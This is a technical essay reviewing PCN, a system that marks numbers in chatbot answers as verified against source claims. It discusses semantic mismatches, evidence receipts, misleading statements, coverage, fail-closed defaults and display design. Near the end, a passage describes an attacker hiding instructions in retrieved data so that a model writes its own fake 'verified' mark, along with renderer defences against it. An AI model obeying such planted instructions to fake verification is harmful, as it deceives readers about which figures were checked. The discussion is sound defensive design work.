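A milder version appears in Solatorio's demonstration. The model wrote that Philippine growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%", but nothing in the record it retrieved suggests that the figure is a projection. Under a policy of rounding to two decimals, the number would have received a badge even though the sentence misdescribes it.

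Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, measured how common these errors are. They gave three models 540 questions about filings by US companies and investment managers. For each number in the answers, they checked separately whether it matched the cited filing and whether it referred to what the answer said it did. One question asked how many shares in Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

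| Model | Number matches the filing | Matches, but with the wrong meaning | The same, without calculation mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 14.9% | 8.3% |

The percentages are shares of all the numbers the researchers could score. The last column, calculated from their counts, leaves out cases where the model's arithmetic was correct and the only fault was a result that differed from the reference answer. Even with these cases excluded, wrong meanings outnumbered failures to match the filing for all three models.

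These errors affected every part of a number's meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 reported ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within a year as its current debt, which is a different item, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reported a first-quarter figure for Microsoft as its year-end figure. Questions about groups of investment managers were the hardest. About 91% of the numbers in those answers matched a filing, but fewer than half had the right meaning.

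PCN's rate of wrong badges could be higher or lower than these figures. The check against the filing ignored scale, so it accepted "$0.54 million" for an amount of $542. A PCN verifier with the right unit data would reject it. The models could also run only six searches per question, and they often lacked the documents they needed. An expert who reviewed a sample found that the automatic scoring made mistakes in both directions, and put the overall share of numbers with the right meaning at 88.0%, compared with the automatic figure of 90.6%.

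Even so, the pattern exposes a weakness in verifiers that only compare values. In this test, current models copied numbers almost perfectly, so a value check had few errors to catch. It would have marked most of the remaining errors as verified.

### What a check of meaning requires

To guarantee that a sentence's meaning matches the claim, a verifier has to compare the claim's fields with what the sentence states. PCN's sample code stores most of these fields but never compares them with the text.

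Let $F(c)$ be the indicator, entity, period and unit of the claim, and let $E(y, t)$ be the same four fields as a program extracts them from the sentence around $t$. A stricter verifier would award a badge only if

$$R(t, c; \Pi) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad E(y, t) = F(c)$$

It is then easy to prove that every number with a badge passes both tests. But passing both tests guarantees a match in meaning only if the extraction is correct, which no proof about the comparison can establish. Systems that translate whole sentences into logic have the same weakness.

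Several financial verifiers check calculations mechanically, with help from XBRL, a format in which companies label each figure in a filing with its concept, period and unit. *VeriFin* (2026) ties each input of a calculation to a labelled figure, recomputes the result and uses a logic solver to test whether the answer agrees with the recomputed result. The two may differ by up to half a unit in the last digit the filing reports. If the test fails, the solver identifies which facts, formulas or statements conflict. *FinVerify* (2026) uses rules to compare the period, unit, scale, entity and accounting basis of every number in a calculation.

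The harder part is deciding which record a sentence refers to. *FinGround* (2026) pairs statements with evidence using a trained model that has an F1 score of 87.2%. (F1 is a single score that reflects both missed and wrong pairs, and a perfect score is 100%.) Luo and colleagues asked people to review 200 statements that their program had judged to contradict a filing, and the reviewers agreed with the program on 188. Most of the disagreements were about the reporting period, the definition of the metric, or whether the evidence was strong enough to contradict the statement.

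Another option is to have the renderer write the sentence, so the verifier doesn't have to read it. If the renderer prints "GDP growth, Philippines, 2024: 5.7%" directly from the claim, the model can't pair the number with the wrong description. This suits tables and summary boxes better than prose, and the model could still write something misleading in the next sentence.

A cruder test would require the claim's indicator, country and year to appear near the number. This would withhold the badge from the correct statement "the economy grew by 5.7% last year", and it could award one in a sentence that mixes up the values for GDP growth and inflation.

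### Receipts that tie an answer to its evidence

A named match relies on the link between a number and its claim. PCN checks that link when it displays the answer, but an auditor may want to check it months later, when the stored answer, citations and logs may no longer belong together. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem for models that use tools. It points out that a citation and a log can each be valid even if the citation belongs to a different statement or the log to a different run.

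Their system issues a receipt for each statement in an answer. The receipt uses SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. If someone changes the text, the fingerprint changes too. Each receipt ties together four things:

- **The statement:** its exact position in the recorded answer, with a fingerprint of its words.
- **The source passage:** the document, the position of the passage, its fingerprint and the quoted text.
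- **The execution:** a fingerprint of every recorded event up to and including the answer, in order.
- **The source version:** which version of the document the model saw, and whether it had permission to see it.

A final fingerprint covers all of these, so moving a part from one receipt to another would change that fingerprint. To check a receipt, the verifier extracts the statement from the stored answer at the recorded position, rereads the source passage and recomputes the fingerprints. It rejects the receipt if anything differs.

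Hu and colleagues tested this with ten kinds of substitution, such as attaching a receipt to a different statement or replacing the source with another version. They ran 128 tests of each kind, and the verifier detected the substitution in 1,275 of the 1,280 tests (99.6%). It caught every swap of evidence, document or version. The table compares receipts with simpler records on three kinds of substitution.

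| What the system stores | Statement swapped | Evidence swapped | Receipt from another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation only | 10.9% | 71.1% | 2.3% |
| Log only | 3.1% | 1.6% | 57.8% |
| Citation and log, stored separately | 18.0% | 73.4% | 63.3% |
| Citation and log with a shared run number | 22.7% | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| Joint receipt | 99.2% | 100% | 99.2% |

A shared run number connects the citation to the right log, but it doesn't show which statement the citation supports, so most swapped statements go unnoticed. When the researchers removed the receipt's checks one at a time, detection of the corresponding attack fell to between 1.6% and 6.3%, while detection of the other attacks did not change.

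The paper doesn't explain the five misses, which were spread over five kinds of attack, including a displaced position and a receipt from another run. Comparing fingerprints should catch any change to the data they cover, so the program may have a fault, or some tests may have left the data unchanged. It is equally odd that a deterministic check reportedly rejected 0.31% of valid receipts. A single real miss refutes a soundness theorem, although a detection rate of 99.6% would be excellent for a statistical detector.

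Even a perfect receipt would not show whether the passage supports the statement. Hu and colleagues call this question support, and their system reports it separately from integrity, which is checked by comparing stored data. Support depends on meaning, and a single combined mark would make that judgement look as certain as the fingerprint comparison.

Their own results show why this separation matters. Two people independently labelled 384 pairs of statements and passages, and a third settled their disagreements. Receipt validity alone accepted 93.75% of the unsupported statements, and only 51% of the statements it accepted had real support. A simple test of shared words accepted 32.3% of the unsupported statements. The researchers then added further rules to that test, one at a time:

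| Rules in use | Unsupported statements accepted |
|---|---|
| Shared words only | 32.3% |
| Plus: every number must appear in the passage | 24.5% |
| Plus: every name must appear | 16.7% |
| Plus: every date or period must appear | 11.5% |
| Plus: no opposites, such as "before" and "after" | 7.3% |

The full set of rules did better than a language model used as a judge, which accepted 12.0%. Checking names and dates improved the results, which supports checking more than the number. But the rules only require each item to appear somewhere in the passage. If the passage reads "growth was 5.7% and inflation was 3.2%", the statement "inflation was 5.7%" passes every rule.

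The receipts also rely on the log being recorded truthfully. The system computes the log's fingerprint after the answer, so if the log was false from the start, the receipt protects the false version.

### Accurate statements that mislead

In *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (April 2026) argue that a sentence could mislead even if a verifier established that it follows from true claims. Their position paper is about systems that translate text into logical formulas and check whether they follow from trusted facts. In this setting, "sound" describes a conclusion that follows validly from true premises.

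The main example starts from one trusted fact, "Tariffs for France will go up 10%." In logic, "A" implies "A or B" for any B, so the system would verify the statement "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." But people who hear "A or B" normally take both to be possible, so they would conclude that other countries might face higher tariffs, which the trusted fact does not support.

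Conditionals cause a similar problem. The same fact implies "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%", because the tariffs will rise whatever happens to interest rates. But readers tend to infer that lower interest rates would prevent the increase.

The same problem occurs with numbers. If growth was 5.7%, then "growth was 5.7% or more" is true. PCN would put a badge on the 5.7, and a reader might well conclude that growth could have been higher.

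Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called *claim expansion*. A language model lists further conclusions people would probably draw from a statement. The system checks each one against the trusted facts and gives the statement a score equal to the share it can prove. If the model lists four conclusions and the system can prove three, the score is 0.75. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent irrelevant conclusions or reproduce social biases, and they suggest discounting conclusions in which the model has little confidence.

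They also consider whether showing people the logical derivation would be enough, and reply that many readers wouldn't inspect it or recognise the problem. Another objection is that people who spread misinformation rarely word it so carefully. They answer that automated systems could learn to produce such wording if it gets past the checks.

The best objection to their proposal is that the score can penalise good statements. Suppose the trusted facts include "It is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates by 0.5%", and an answer repeats this word for word. Readers will infer that the Fed may also not raise rates. Chan and colleagues themselves call this inference acceptable, but it doesn't follow logically, so the system can't prove it and lowers the score, even though the answer quotes the source exactly.

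The remedy also depends on language models being able to predict what people will infer. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, tested seven models and found that most tended to apply logical rules more rigidly than people do, which gives reason to doubt that models can make these predictions. Newer models may do better, but the position paper contains no experiment that tests claim expansion.

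Despite these objections, the argument about misleading statements is still a reason to add a second signal, and the badge can keep its narrower meaning. Chan and colleagues resist adding another requirement to logical soundness because the combined test would reject acceptable statements that don't follow logically. But a fail-closed verifier only withholds the badge from such statements, without declaring them false. If a model predicts that readers will draw an unsupported conclusion, that prediction could appear as a separate warning, just as Hu and colleagues report support separately from integrity. A wrong prediction would give the reader a needless warning, but the badge would still mean exactly what the verifier proved.

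## Stating completeness and finding what it leaves out

A verifier that never marks a wrong number as verified may still leave many correct ones unmarked. PCN's completeness theorem rules this out for numbers the language model has tagged properly. If the model tags a number $t$ with a claim $c$ from the claim set and $R(t, c; \Pi) = 1$, the verifier labels $t$ verified. In a realistic answer, though, many correct numbers don't meet these conditions, so the theorem can hold while nearly a third of the correct numbers have no badge.

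### What the proof needs

Solatorio argues in a one-sentence proof that the verifier accepts every token that complies with the policy because it is deterministic. Determinism alone doesn't establish this, since a program that labels every number unverified is also deterministic but accepts nothing. Determinism only ensures that an honest token can't pass in one run and fail in the next. The rest of the proof comes from the verifier's steps. The program finds the tag, looks up its identifier to get the claim $c$, computes $R(t, c; \Pi) = 1$ and awards the badge, and no later step removes it.

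The proof depends on two conditions that the theorem doesn't mention. The program must recognise the tag, and the lookup must return the claim that the model was given under that identifier. The sample code in Solatorio's appendix recognises a tag only if the identifier is in double quotation marks and the tagged text is on one line. A model that uses single quotation marks gets no badge, even if its number is accurate.

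The code also stores claims in a table where a second claim with the same identifier replaces the first. The identifiers in the appendix, such as 0328 and 5e1f, have four characters. If they are random hexadecimal strings, there are 65,536 possibilities, and a set of 300 claims has about an even chance of containing a duplicate identifier. A correct number tagged with the replaced claim would then get a warning, which longer identifiers would prevent.

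The word "honest" covers three requirements, and a correct number can fail any of them:

- **The model tags the number.** A correct 5.7 without a tag is a bare number.
- **The tag names a claim in the set.** A model may recall a figure correctly from its training, but if the retriever didn't fetch the record, there is no claim to name.
- **The number satisfies the policy.** The 5.69 in Solatorio's demonstration had the right tag but failed under exact equality.

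The World Bank's project site lists "completeness" among PCN's formal properties without the condition about honest tokens, although it refers developers to the paper. Someone who reads only the list could easily expect a badge on every correct number.

### An answer with 40 numbers

Suppose an answer contains 40 numbers and the policy requires exact equality. The model tags 30 of them. Of these, 27 match their claims and 3 are correct roundings that the policy rejects. Of the 10 untagged numbers, 9 are correct.

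| Numbers in the answer | Count | Correct | The reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged, equal to the claim | 27 | 27 | Badge |
| Tagged, correctly rounded | 3 | 3 | Warning |
| Untagged | 10 | 9 | No mark |
| Total | 40 | 39 | |

There are 27 honest tokens and all 27 have badges, so the theorem holds. But the answer contains 39 correct numbers, so coverage, the share of correct numbers with a badge, is only 69%. It is the product of two rates:

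$$\text{coverage} = \underbrace{\frac{30}{39}}_{\text{tagged}} \times \underbrace{\frac{27}{30}}_{\text{accepted by the policy}} = \frac{27}{39} \approx 69\%$$

A policy that permits the three roundings would raise coverage to 77%. Getting the model to tag every number would raise it to 90%, if the exact policy accepted 90% of the nine additional correct numbers, as it did with the first 30. The claim set would need to have records for those nine numbers.

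The warnings in this answer are also misleading, because all three are on correct numbers and the only wrong number is unmarked. If the model had tagged that number with the right claim, the reader would have seen a warning there. Better tagging therefore exposes errors as well as adding badges.

The theorem sets no minimum for coverage. If the model never used a tag, there would be no honest tokens and no badges, and the theorem would still be true.

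### Getting the model to tag its numbers

Solatorio names prompting, fine-tuning and constrained decoding as remedies for missing tags. PCN's demonstration relies on prompting, and its instructions call the tags mandatory. This strict wording is probably sensible, because in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026), every model tested chose sentences with numbers for citation less often than people did. The shortfall was 22.6% for Mistral Small, but no more than 1.5% for GPT-5 and Claude.

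There are no published figures for how often models produce PCN tags, but a medical study offers a close parallel. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 synthetic questions about clinical guidelines. They prompted each model to follow every clinical claim with a marker containing the identifier of a guideline section and a short quote from that section. They then counted how many sentences with a clinical claim passed each stage of checking.

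| Model | Has a citation | Has an accurate quote | Quote fully supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99.1% | 78.3% |

Eleven of the 14 models cited a source for more than 90% of these sentences, with no training for the task. This suggests that prompting is enough to get most current models to tag reliably. PCN requires slightly more, though, because a sentence with three numbers needs three tags.

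The last column matters more for a claim-checking verifier. Claude Opus 5 almost always attached an accurate quote, but fewer than four in ten of its sentences had full support from their quotes. Most of the others had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share with full support rose to 85.1%. So the evidence was usually available, and the model had selected too little of it. (A language model judged whether the quotes supported the sentences, and the researchers validated it against human judgements.)

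In *Cited but Unused* (2026), citation rates rose sharply with model size. A model with half a billion parameters cited a source for 12% of the claims it took from the supplied passages, and one with 1.5 billion did so for 53%. Four larger models, still small by current standards, reached 93% to 98%, but they also cited sources for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory. A citation is therefore poor evidence that the model took the number from the source, so a verifier still has to compare the values.

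*ScientistOne* (2026) describes a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them, tagging every sentence that contains a number with a line of the experiment log. Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 extracted numbers (98.1%) matched the line in the tag. Most of the 12 failures were extraction mistakes, such as reading the "80" in "80GB GPU" as a result. The matching rule allowed a 5% difference, so a claim of 5.7 would match anything from about 5.42 to 5.98. The 98.1% also doesn't show what share of numbers were tagged, since numbers in untagged sentences may never have been counted.

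Fine-tuning can help models that don't follow the prompt. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning raised the F1 score for citations by 34.1 points. But it can also do damage. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), one model trained on financial text wrote the same invented figure, "USD 3.3 billion", in 37% of its outputs, whatever the input. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explicitly teach a model when to leave a number out. PCN would not badge the invented figure unless it happened to match a claim in the set, but the figure would still appear in the answer. A developer who fine-tunes for tags should therefore also measure the rate of wrong numbers.

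Constrained decoding restricts which characters or words the model can produce next. The decoder could forbid digits outside a tag and permit only identifiers in the claim set, which would guarantee that every numeral has a valid tag. But answers also contain numbers that have no claim, such as the 3 in "3 reasons". The format would need a separate tag for those, or the model would have to attach an irrelevant claim. The constraint would also miss numbers written as words, such as "six". A stricter decoder could permit only the claim's own value after its identifier, so that the decoder effectively writes the number instead of the model.

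### Letting the renderer insert the number

A simpler way to achieve this is to have the model write only a reference and the renderer fill in the value. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents a version called SymGen. The model receives data as labelled fields, such as the statistics of a basketball game. It writes a summary with field names in double braces where the values should go, and a parser replaces each name with the stored value. In a variant called indirect SymGen, the model first writes ordinary text and then converts it, which takes about twice as many tokens.

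Insertion prevents misquotation, such as turning 5.7 into 6, because the model never writes the digits. The renderer also rounds the numbers, so it can print 5.692 as 5.7 in the form the policy requires. In the 40-number example, all 30 tagged numbers would get badges, raising coverage from 69% to 77%. The 10 bare numbers would remain, because the model can still write digits directly into its prose.

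The renderer can handle fairly complicated formatting. In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026), a deterministic program fills placeholders in German medical notes and changes name endings to fit the grammar, such as "Fehling" to "Fehlings". It records its position in the text immediately before and after writing each value. A verifier that did the same could identify exactly which characters came from a claim, without extracting a number from finished text.

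If the model names a field that doesn't exist, SymGen prints "undefined", an obvious error that is much safer than a plausible number. In the tests on biographies and basketball summaries, at most 4% of outputs in any setting contained this error. But answer quality sometimes fell. On 32 financial questions without examples in the prompt, the share of acceptable answers from GPT-3.5 dropped from 93.75% to 65.63% when it had to write references. For GPT-4 it dropped only to 87.5%, or 90.63% with the indirect method. Both models are very old, and current ones would probably lose less.

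### The wrong reference

Insertion doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right claim. If the model writes "Inflation was" and then refers to the claim for GDP growth, the renderer prints the GDP growth figure, 5.7%, as the inflation rate.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested SymGen's references in summaries of 20 basketball games. Three of the researchers judged every reference and found 99.77% correct for GPT-3.5 and 99.52% for GPT-4. The team also tried adding references after the fact by searching ordinary text for each stored value and linking it to the field that contained it. Only 35% to 46% of those references were correct. Basketball statistics contain many identical small numbers, so this is strong evidence for having the model name its claim instead of searching the claim set for a match.

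But SymGen's data came from a single game at a time, with clear labels for every field. References will probably be less accurate when the model must search long documents with many similar entries, such as company filings.

Insertion can hide an error that PCN would catch. Suppose the model should report GDP growth of 5.7% but names the claim for inflation, which is 3.2%. Under PCN, the model writes 5.7, the verifier compares it with 3.2, and the reader sees a warning. Under insertion, the renderer prints "GDP growth was 3.2%" and gives it a badge. The digits the model writes are therefore useful as a check on whether it named the right claim.

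A renderer could use both methods. The model would write the number inside the tag as it does now, and the verifier would check it against the claim. If the two values matched, the renderer would replace the model's digits with the claim's value in the approved format. This would catch slips in the identifier, but not cases where the model selects the wrong record and copies its number correctly.

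People don't necessarily notice wrong references either. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues gave 60 people summaries of basketball games. In some, the researchers had replaced one reference with another whose value differed by at most two. SymGen's annotations let readers hover over a number to see its source. With them, readers decided 20% faster on average but were no more likely to find the errors.

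*Beyond fabrication* (2026), which studies papers written by AI research agents, tests for misattributed numbers automatically. Let $W$ be the set of words around a number and $L$ the set of words that label a stored value equal to it. The test computes

$$s = \frac{|W \cap L|}{\sqrt{|W \cup L|}\,\sqrt{|W|}}$$

and takes the highest score among all stored values that match the number. Suppose the labels are "GDP", "growth", "Philippines" and "2024", and the program counts only exact matches between content words. The sentence "GDP growth in the Philippines in 2024 was 5.7%" scores 1. Replacing "GDP growth" with "Inflation" lowers the score to 0.52, as it should. But the correct sentence "The economy of the Philippines expanded by 5.7% in 2024" scores only 0.41. A threshold strict enough to reject the false sentence would reject this true one too, so the score would need a good list of synonyms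 before it could decide who gets a badge.

### Why more checks mark fewer true claims

Adding a check like this improves soundness, because fewer wrong numbers get badges, but it reduces completeness. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out this trade-off for a person who questions a language model about a claim. In their running example, the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts. In each round the person checks one detail, such as whether a speaker's two sessions overlap. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough checks pass.

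Let $\bar{q}$ be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check. For a true claim, let $a$ be the minimum chance that the model gives an adequate answer, and $c$ the minimum chance that the person then carries out the check correctly. If these limits are the same in all $n$ rounds,

$$P(\text{accept a false claim}) \le \bar{q}^{\,n} \qquad P(\text{accept a true claim}) \ge (ac)^n$$

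The rounds don't have to be independent, as long as the limits hold whatever happened in earlier rounds. Both quantities shrink as $n$ grows. For example, suppose the checks are independent, a false claim passes each one with probability 0.5, and a true claim passes each one with probability 0.98.

| Checks | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 90% |
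| 7 | 0.8% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 67% |

Ten checks accept only 0.1% of false claims, but they also reject 18% of true ones. A developer who wants to accept at most 1% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones can use between 7 and 11 checks. If the developer wants to accept at least 90% of true claims, no number of checks meets both targets, and each check has to be made better.

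Weak checks make the problem much worse. In a schedule with 100 requirements, a single conflict may violate only one, so a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. If the person carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, limiting false acceptance to 5% requires more than 300 passed checks. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is then practically zero.

PCN's comparison of a number with its claim doesn't have this trade-off because it is exact and deterministic. The trade-off begins when a developer adds checks that can make mistakes. Suppose four programs read the indicator, entity, period and unit from the sentence, each independently accepts a correct sentence 98% of the time, and a badge requires all four to accept. Only 92% of honest tokens in correct sentences would still get a badge, and PCN's completeness theorem would no longer be true as written.

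PCN's theorem has no counterpart to the factor $a$. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's completeness guarantee accounts for the model's failures, whereas Solatorio assumes honest tokens. A comparable guarantee for PCN would be that if the model produces an honest token for each correct number with probability at least $a$, then on average at least a fraction $a$ of correct numbers gets a badge. A developer would have to estimate $a$ from samples of real answers.

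Zhang, Foster and Sedoc didn't test people, so the reliability figures in their examples are assumptions. They ran simulations with a language model in the person's place, but without the formal acceptance rule. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 4.4% of false initial answers and 54.2% of true ones. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32.1% of false answers and 25.0% of true ones. If a false claim is at least as likely as a true one to pass each check, adding more checks can't distinguish true claims from false ones.

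### When the answer omits something

Readers may also take "complete" to mean that the answer leaves out nothing important. The study of models that interpret medical images used the word in a similar sense. PCN's theorem concerns only numbers already in the answer, so it doesn't address omissions.

Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, distinguishes the two kinds of guarantee. Let $D$ be the set of items in an answer and $P(x)$ the property that the question asks about. A check of the stated items can establish that all of them are correct:

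$$\forall x \in D:\ P(x)$$

To establish that nothing is missing, it would have to show the converse:

$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow x \in D$$

In one of Yin's experiments, a model had to find the values of $a$ that satisfied a condition, and it answered $a = 2$. A program substituted 2 into the condition and accepted the answer. The full solution was $\{0, 2\}$, but the program checked only the value it was given, so it could not detect that 0 was missing.

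The same is true of claim-checking verifiers. Suppose the question is which countries in a region grew by more than 5%, and the answer $y$ lists two countries with a badge on each figure. Now add a claim $c'$ to the claim set, with a new identifier, for a third country that grew by 6.1%. No tag in $y$ refers to $c'$, so every lookup returns the same claim as before:

$$A(y, C \cup \{c'\}; \Pi) = A(y, C; \Pi)$$

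The labels haven't changed, but an answer that was complete for the first claim set is incomplete for the second. No program given only the stated values and their claims can tell the two situations apart.

For some questions, a different program could find omissions by selecting every claim with growth above 5% and comparing that list with the countries in the answer. Yin solves the mathematical problem in the same way, by computing the full set of solutions and comparing it with the model's answer. This check is complete only relative to the data, so it would miss any country that the retriever missed.

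A fixed list of required items also helps to find omissions. Yin used the Alvarado score, which assesses suspected appendicitis from eight inputs. In one case with missing inputs, the program returned a range of 3 to 8 instead of a single score, and did not support a firm diagnosis. A statistics chatbot could similarly check every country summary against a list of required indicators and tell the reader which ones are missing.

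The distinction between correct and complete answers follows from the definitions, as Yin acknowledges, so it doesn't depend on the paper's results. For anything beyond that distinction, the paper is modest evidence. It has a single author, its experiments use one model family, and Yin classified 11 of the 17 papers in its survey from their abstracts alone. No independent human raters have tested the classification. In the paper's mathematics experiment, a system with verification solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the model alone solved all 20 each time.

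Many questions have no fixed list of relevant facts. If someone asks how the Philippine economy is doing, an answer could report growth of 5.7% and leave out a sharp rise in unemployment, yet still have a verification badge on every number. A language model could suggest important missing figures, but it could misjudge which ones are relevant.

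## Making unverified the default, in the software and for the reader

In the answer with 40 numbers, 13 had no badge, and 12 of those were correct. PCN's fail-closed theorem covers these 13. It is easy to prove, and it guarantees that the software treats a number as unverified unless a check succeeds. Solatorio also claims that the absence of a mark "communicates uncertainty" to readers. Studies of similar marks in web browsers give good reason to doubt this.

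### The three cases in the theorem

Under the theorem, the verifier must label a number unverified if it has no valid reference, its tag names a claim that doesn't exist, or it doesn't match its claim. The soundness proof also shows this, because every number starts as unverified and only a successful match changes its label.

The proof assumes that the matching rule $R$ always returns 0 or 1. If the comparison crashes, times out or produces a meaningless result, the label depends on how the developer wrote the code.

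### Permission instead of exclusion

The principle behind the theorem goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which calls it "fail-safe defaults". A system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it, rather than permitting access unless it finds a reason to refuse.

For a verifier, the two approaches correspond to two ways of writing the same test:

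- **Permission:** award a badge if $R = 1$, and otherwise leave the number unverified.
- **Exclusion:** leave the number unverified if $R = 0$, and otherwise award a badge.

These give the same labels when $R$ is 0 or 1, but when $R$ has no value, only the second version awards a badge.

This can easily happen by accident. Suppose a developer writes a tolerance check in JavaScript that shows a warning if the gap between the number and the claim exceeds 0.1, and a badge otherwise. The claim is 5.7 and the model writes "nine" inside the tag. JavaScript converts "nine" to NaN ("not a number"), so the gap is also NaN. The test of whether NaN exceeds 0.1 is false, so the program puts a badge on "nine". If the developer instead shows the badge only when the gap is at most 0.1, that test is also false and "nine" stays unverified.

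Saltzer and Schroeder's second argument for their principle was that mistakes are easier to detect in a permission-based system. Such a mistake usually locks out someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in an exclusion-based system lets someone in, and nobody may notice.

This second argument is weaker for PCN. If an update to the model changes the format of its tags, every badge may disappear at once. No number gets a false badge, but the answers then look like those of any other chatbot, and readers may not notice that the badges are missing. The developer should therefore track how many badges each answer gets and investigate a sudden drop.

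### Failures outside the theorem

A number can reach the screen in several ways that the three cases leave out.

| Failure | What can go wrong | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Number in words | The parser looks for digits and misses "six per cent" | Recognise common number words, and never announce that a whole answer passed |
| Crash or timeout | The program shows labels left over from an earlier check | Clear all marks first, and tell the reader that the check did not finish |
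| Duplicate identifier | The lookup returns a different claim, which may match by chance | Reject any identifier that two different claims share |
| Claim with no value | JavaScript arithmetic treats an empty value as zero, so 0 matches | Leave out any claim without a number |
| Partly streamed text | A badge appears on 5.7 before the model adds "billion" | Wait until the sentence is complete |
| Revised claim | An old answer keeps its badge after the source changes the figure | Check again whenever someone opens the answer |
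| Export | Copying the answer into a plain document removes the warnings | Write the labels out as words |

The theorem covers only the numeric spans that the program finds, though a reader could take it to cover every number in the text. If the program misses a number written in words, such as "six per cent", that number gets no label. The reader sees no badge beside it, which is correct, but a message such as "all 12 numbers verified" would be false because it leaves that number out.

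Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still generating it. Solatorio's sample code recognises a tag only after its closing part arrives, so a half-written number can't get a badge. But the rest of the sentence can still change what the number means. If "Growth was 5.7%" continues with "below the forecast", a badge that appeared early would have marked as verified a claim that isn't in the finished answer.

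If the source revises a figure, removing the old badge is safe but hides useful information, because an analyst who quoted 5.7 in March may need to show that it was correct then. A dated label such as "matched the source on 3 March" would keep that information and stay true after the revision.

Copying a number into a report strips its badge or warning, and losing a warning is worse. Without its badge, a verified 5.7 is still correct to report, and the reader only misses the fact that it was checked, but without its warning, a 6 that failed the check looks like any other number. Exported text should therefore say "6 (failed check)", even though it looks clumsy.

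### The "pending" state in the sample code

In Solatorio's sample code, if the table of claims doesn't contain the tag's identifier, the function displays the number with a small mark whose tooltip reads "Needs verification". It does the same if the table itself is missing, so a failed retrieval can't produce a badge. The mark also has a label for screen readers.

This state is named "pending" in the code, which isn't one of the paper's categories of verified, bare and flagged. The name suits a claim that hasn't arrived yet, since the program collects claims while the model works. But an invented identifier is also marked "pending", and a reader may reasonably wait for a result even though its claim will never arrive.

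PCN's published software uses the same terminology. The World Bank's project site describes components for "verified/pending claim marks", with no separate mark for a failed check. A clearer design would use "pending" only while the answer or the data is still arriving. Once both are complete, the program would replace any remaining "pending" mark with a warning that the claim doesn't exist.

The sample function also writes its marks into the text of the answer. It removes old marks before each check, but if an application saves the marked text and the next check crashes, the reader may still see the old marks. It is safer to store the labels separately and redraw the marks each time the answer appears.

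### Who can draw the mark

A model might write a check mark or the word "verified" beside its own number, perhaps because an attacker has hidden instructions in the data it reads. Solatorio proves in the renderer-robustness theorem that if the renderer computes the verification status itself, no symbols, words or HTML tags in the answer can cause the verifier to label an unverified number as verified. This follows because the label depends only on the result of $R$.

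Solatorio concludes that nobody can fake the mark by manipulating the text. This goes further than the theorem, which concerns the label inside the program and not what appears on the screen. Let $V$ be the set of numbers that the verifier labels verified, and $M$ the set of numbers beside which the reader sees something that looks like a verification mark. The theorem guarantees that symbols in the text can't add a number to $V$. The reader needs a different guarantee:

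$$M \subseteq V$$

This holds only if everything that looks like a badge comes from the renderer. The program can ensure this by displaying the model's output as plain text, removing symbols that resemble the badge, and adding real badges from its own list of labels. The sample code cleans only the text inside claim tags, so a full implementation would also have to clean the rest of the answer.

Web browsers have an easier task because their security marks appear in the address bar, where a web page can't write. PCN's badge appears within the model's text, where the model can also write a plain check mark. Readers can tell the two apart by hovering, since only the badge opens a panel, but only if they try it.

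### Show, warn or withhold

When a number isn't verified, the program can show it without a mark, show it with a warning, or withhold it. PCN shows bare numbers without a mark and numbers that fail a check with a warning. The paper's introduction says PCN blocks or corrects unverifiable numbers, but the rest of the paper describes a system that always shows them.

The 13 unverified numbers in the 40-number answer illustrate the costs.

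| Treatment of all 13 unverified numbers | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | The reader sees the whole answer without clutter | The wrong number looks the same as 12 correct ones |
| Warning | The wrong number gets a warning | So do 12 correct ones |
| Withhold | The wrong number disappears | So do 12 correct ones |

The right choice depends on how harmful a wrong number is. Let $p$ be the share of unverified numbers that are wrong, $H$ the harm from showing a wrong one, and $B$ the benefit from showing a correct one. Withholding is better than showing the numbers unmarked if

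$$pH > (1 - p)B, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{H}{B} > \frac{1 - p}{p}$$

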